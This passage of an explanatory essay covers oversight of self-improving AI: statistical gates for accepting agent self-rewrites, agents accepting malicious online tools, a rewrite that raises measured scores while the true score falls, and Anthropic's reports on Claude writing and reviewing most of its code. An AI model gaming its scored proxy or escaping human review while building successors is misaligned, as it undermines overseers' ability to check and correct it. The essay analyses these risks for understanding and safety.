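Even with access to code, the agents failed to recognise and reject malicious tools they found online nearly 93 per cent of the time. But the methods in the study selected for performance and had no separate safety check. The results are therefore evidence of what can happen without such checks, and don't show that the checks would fail. Newer models may also do better.

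### Statistical tests instead of proofs

Benchmark scores are noisy. If an agent has an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score will typically vary by about 6.5 percentage points from luck alone. A system that accepts every change that raises its score will therefore accept many that have no effect or make it worse.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that limits the risk of ever accepting a rewrite that is not an improvement. One part of the system can generate rewrites by any method. The gate, which is separate, tests them and accepts a rewrite only if the evidence is strong enough. The designers choose the total risk they will tolerate over the agent's whole life, and the gate divides that risk among all the tests.

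If the designers will tolerate a total risk of 5 per cent, they could allow the kth test a risk of 0.03/k², which is 3 per cent for the first test, 0.75 per cent for the second and 0.33 per cent for the third. These allowances add up to less than 5 per cent however many tests there are, whereas a fixed risk per rewrite would keep accumulating.

Later rewrites need stronger evidence, but the number of tasks required grows slowly. Suppose the gate runs the old and new versions on the same n tasks, and the share solved rises by d. If the new version is no better, the probability of a gain at least this large is at most e^(−nd²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality. For an observed gain of 5 percentage points, the gate would need about 2,800 tasks for the first rewrite, 13,900 for the thousandth and 36,000 for the billionth. More refined statistical tests may need fewer. The Darwin Gödel Machine used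 at most 200 tasks per agent on SWE-bench, so it could not have met this standard for small gains.

Fallenstein thought that billions of rewrites would require hundreds of billions of trials, but this result doesn't contradict her, because she was asking about rare disasters and this gate tests average performance. A new version could solve 5 per cent more tasks and also destroy its own goal once in every 10 billion uses, which a test on 36,000 tasks is unlikely to reveal.

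Each test must also remain valid given everything that happened before it. If the proposer learns from its results on certain tasks and the gate then reuses those tasks, the calculation no longer holds, so a long series of rewrites may need a very large supply of fresh tasks. The guarantee covers only the score the designers specified, so it does not rule out the steady decline that *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs, in which the measured score rises while the true score falls. Wu and colleagues present their guarantee as weaker than a proof. Other researchers are pursuing the same approach, as in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026).

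### Who reads the code at the laboratories

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

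An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they go in. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement. But the author and reviewer are now often versions of the same model, which may share blind spots.

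People review code too, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading new code would need a full working day to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic gives no figure for how much of the new code people read.

It is also unclear how well people understand the code they read. Anthropic's standard for good code includes whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. These are opinions, and Anthropic reports no test of whether engineers could explain the code or find faults in it. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

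Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a research project, with little human direction, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

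Claude does not yet build its successor alone, because people at Anthropic still set the main goals and judge the results. *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company as saying that each version of Claude could eventually build the next "without human involvement". It also reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described such self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. Anthropic worries that the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder for people to understand.
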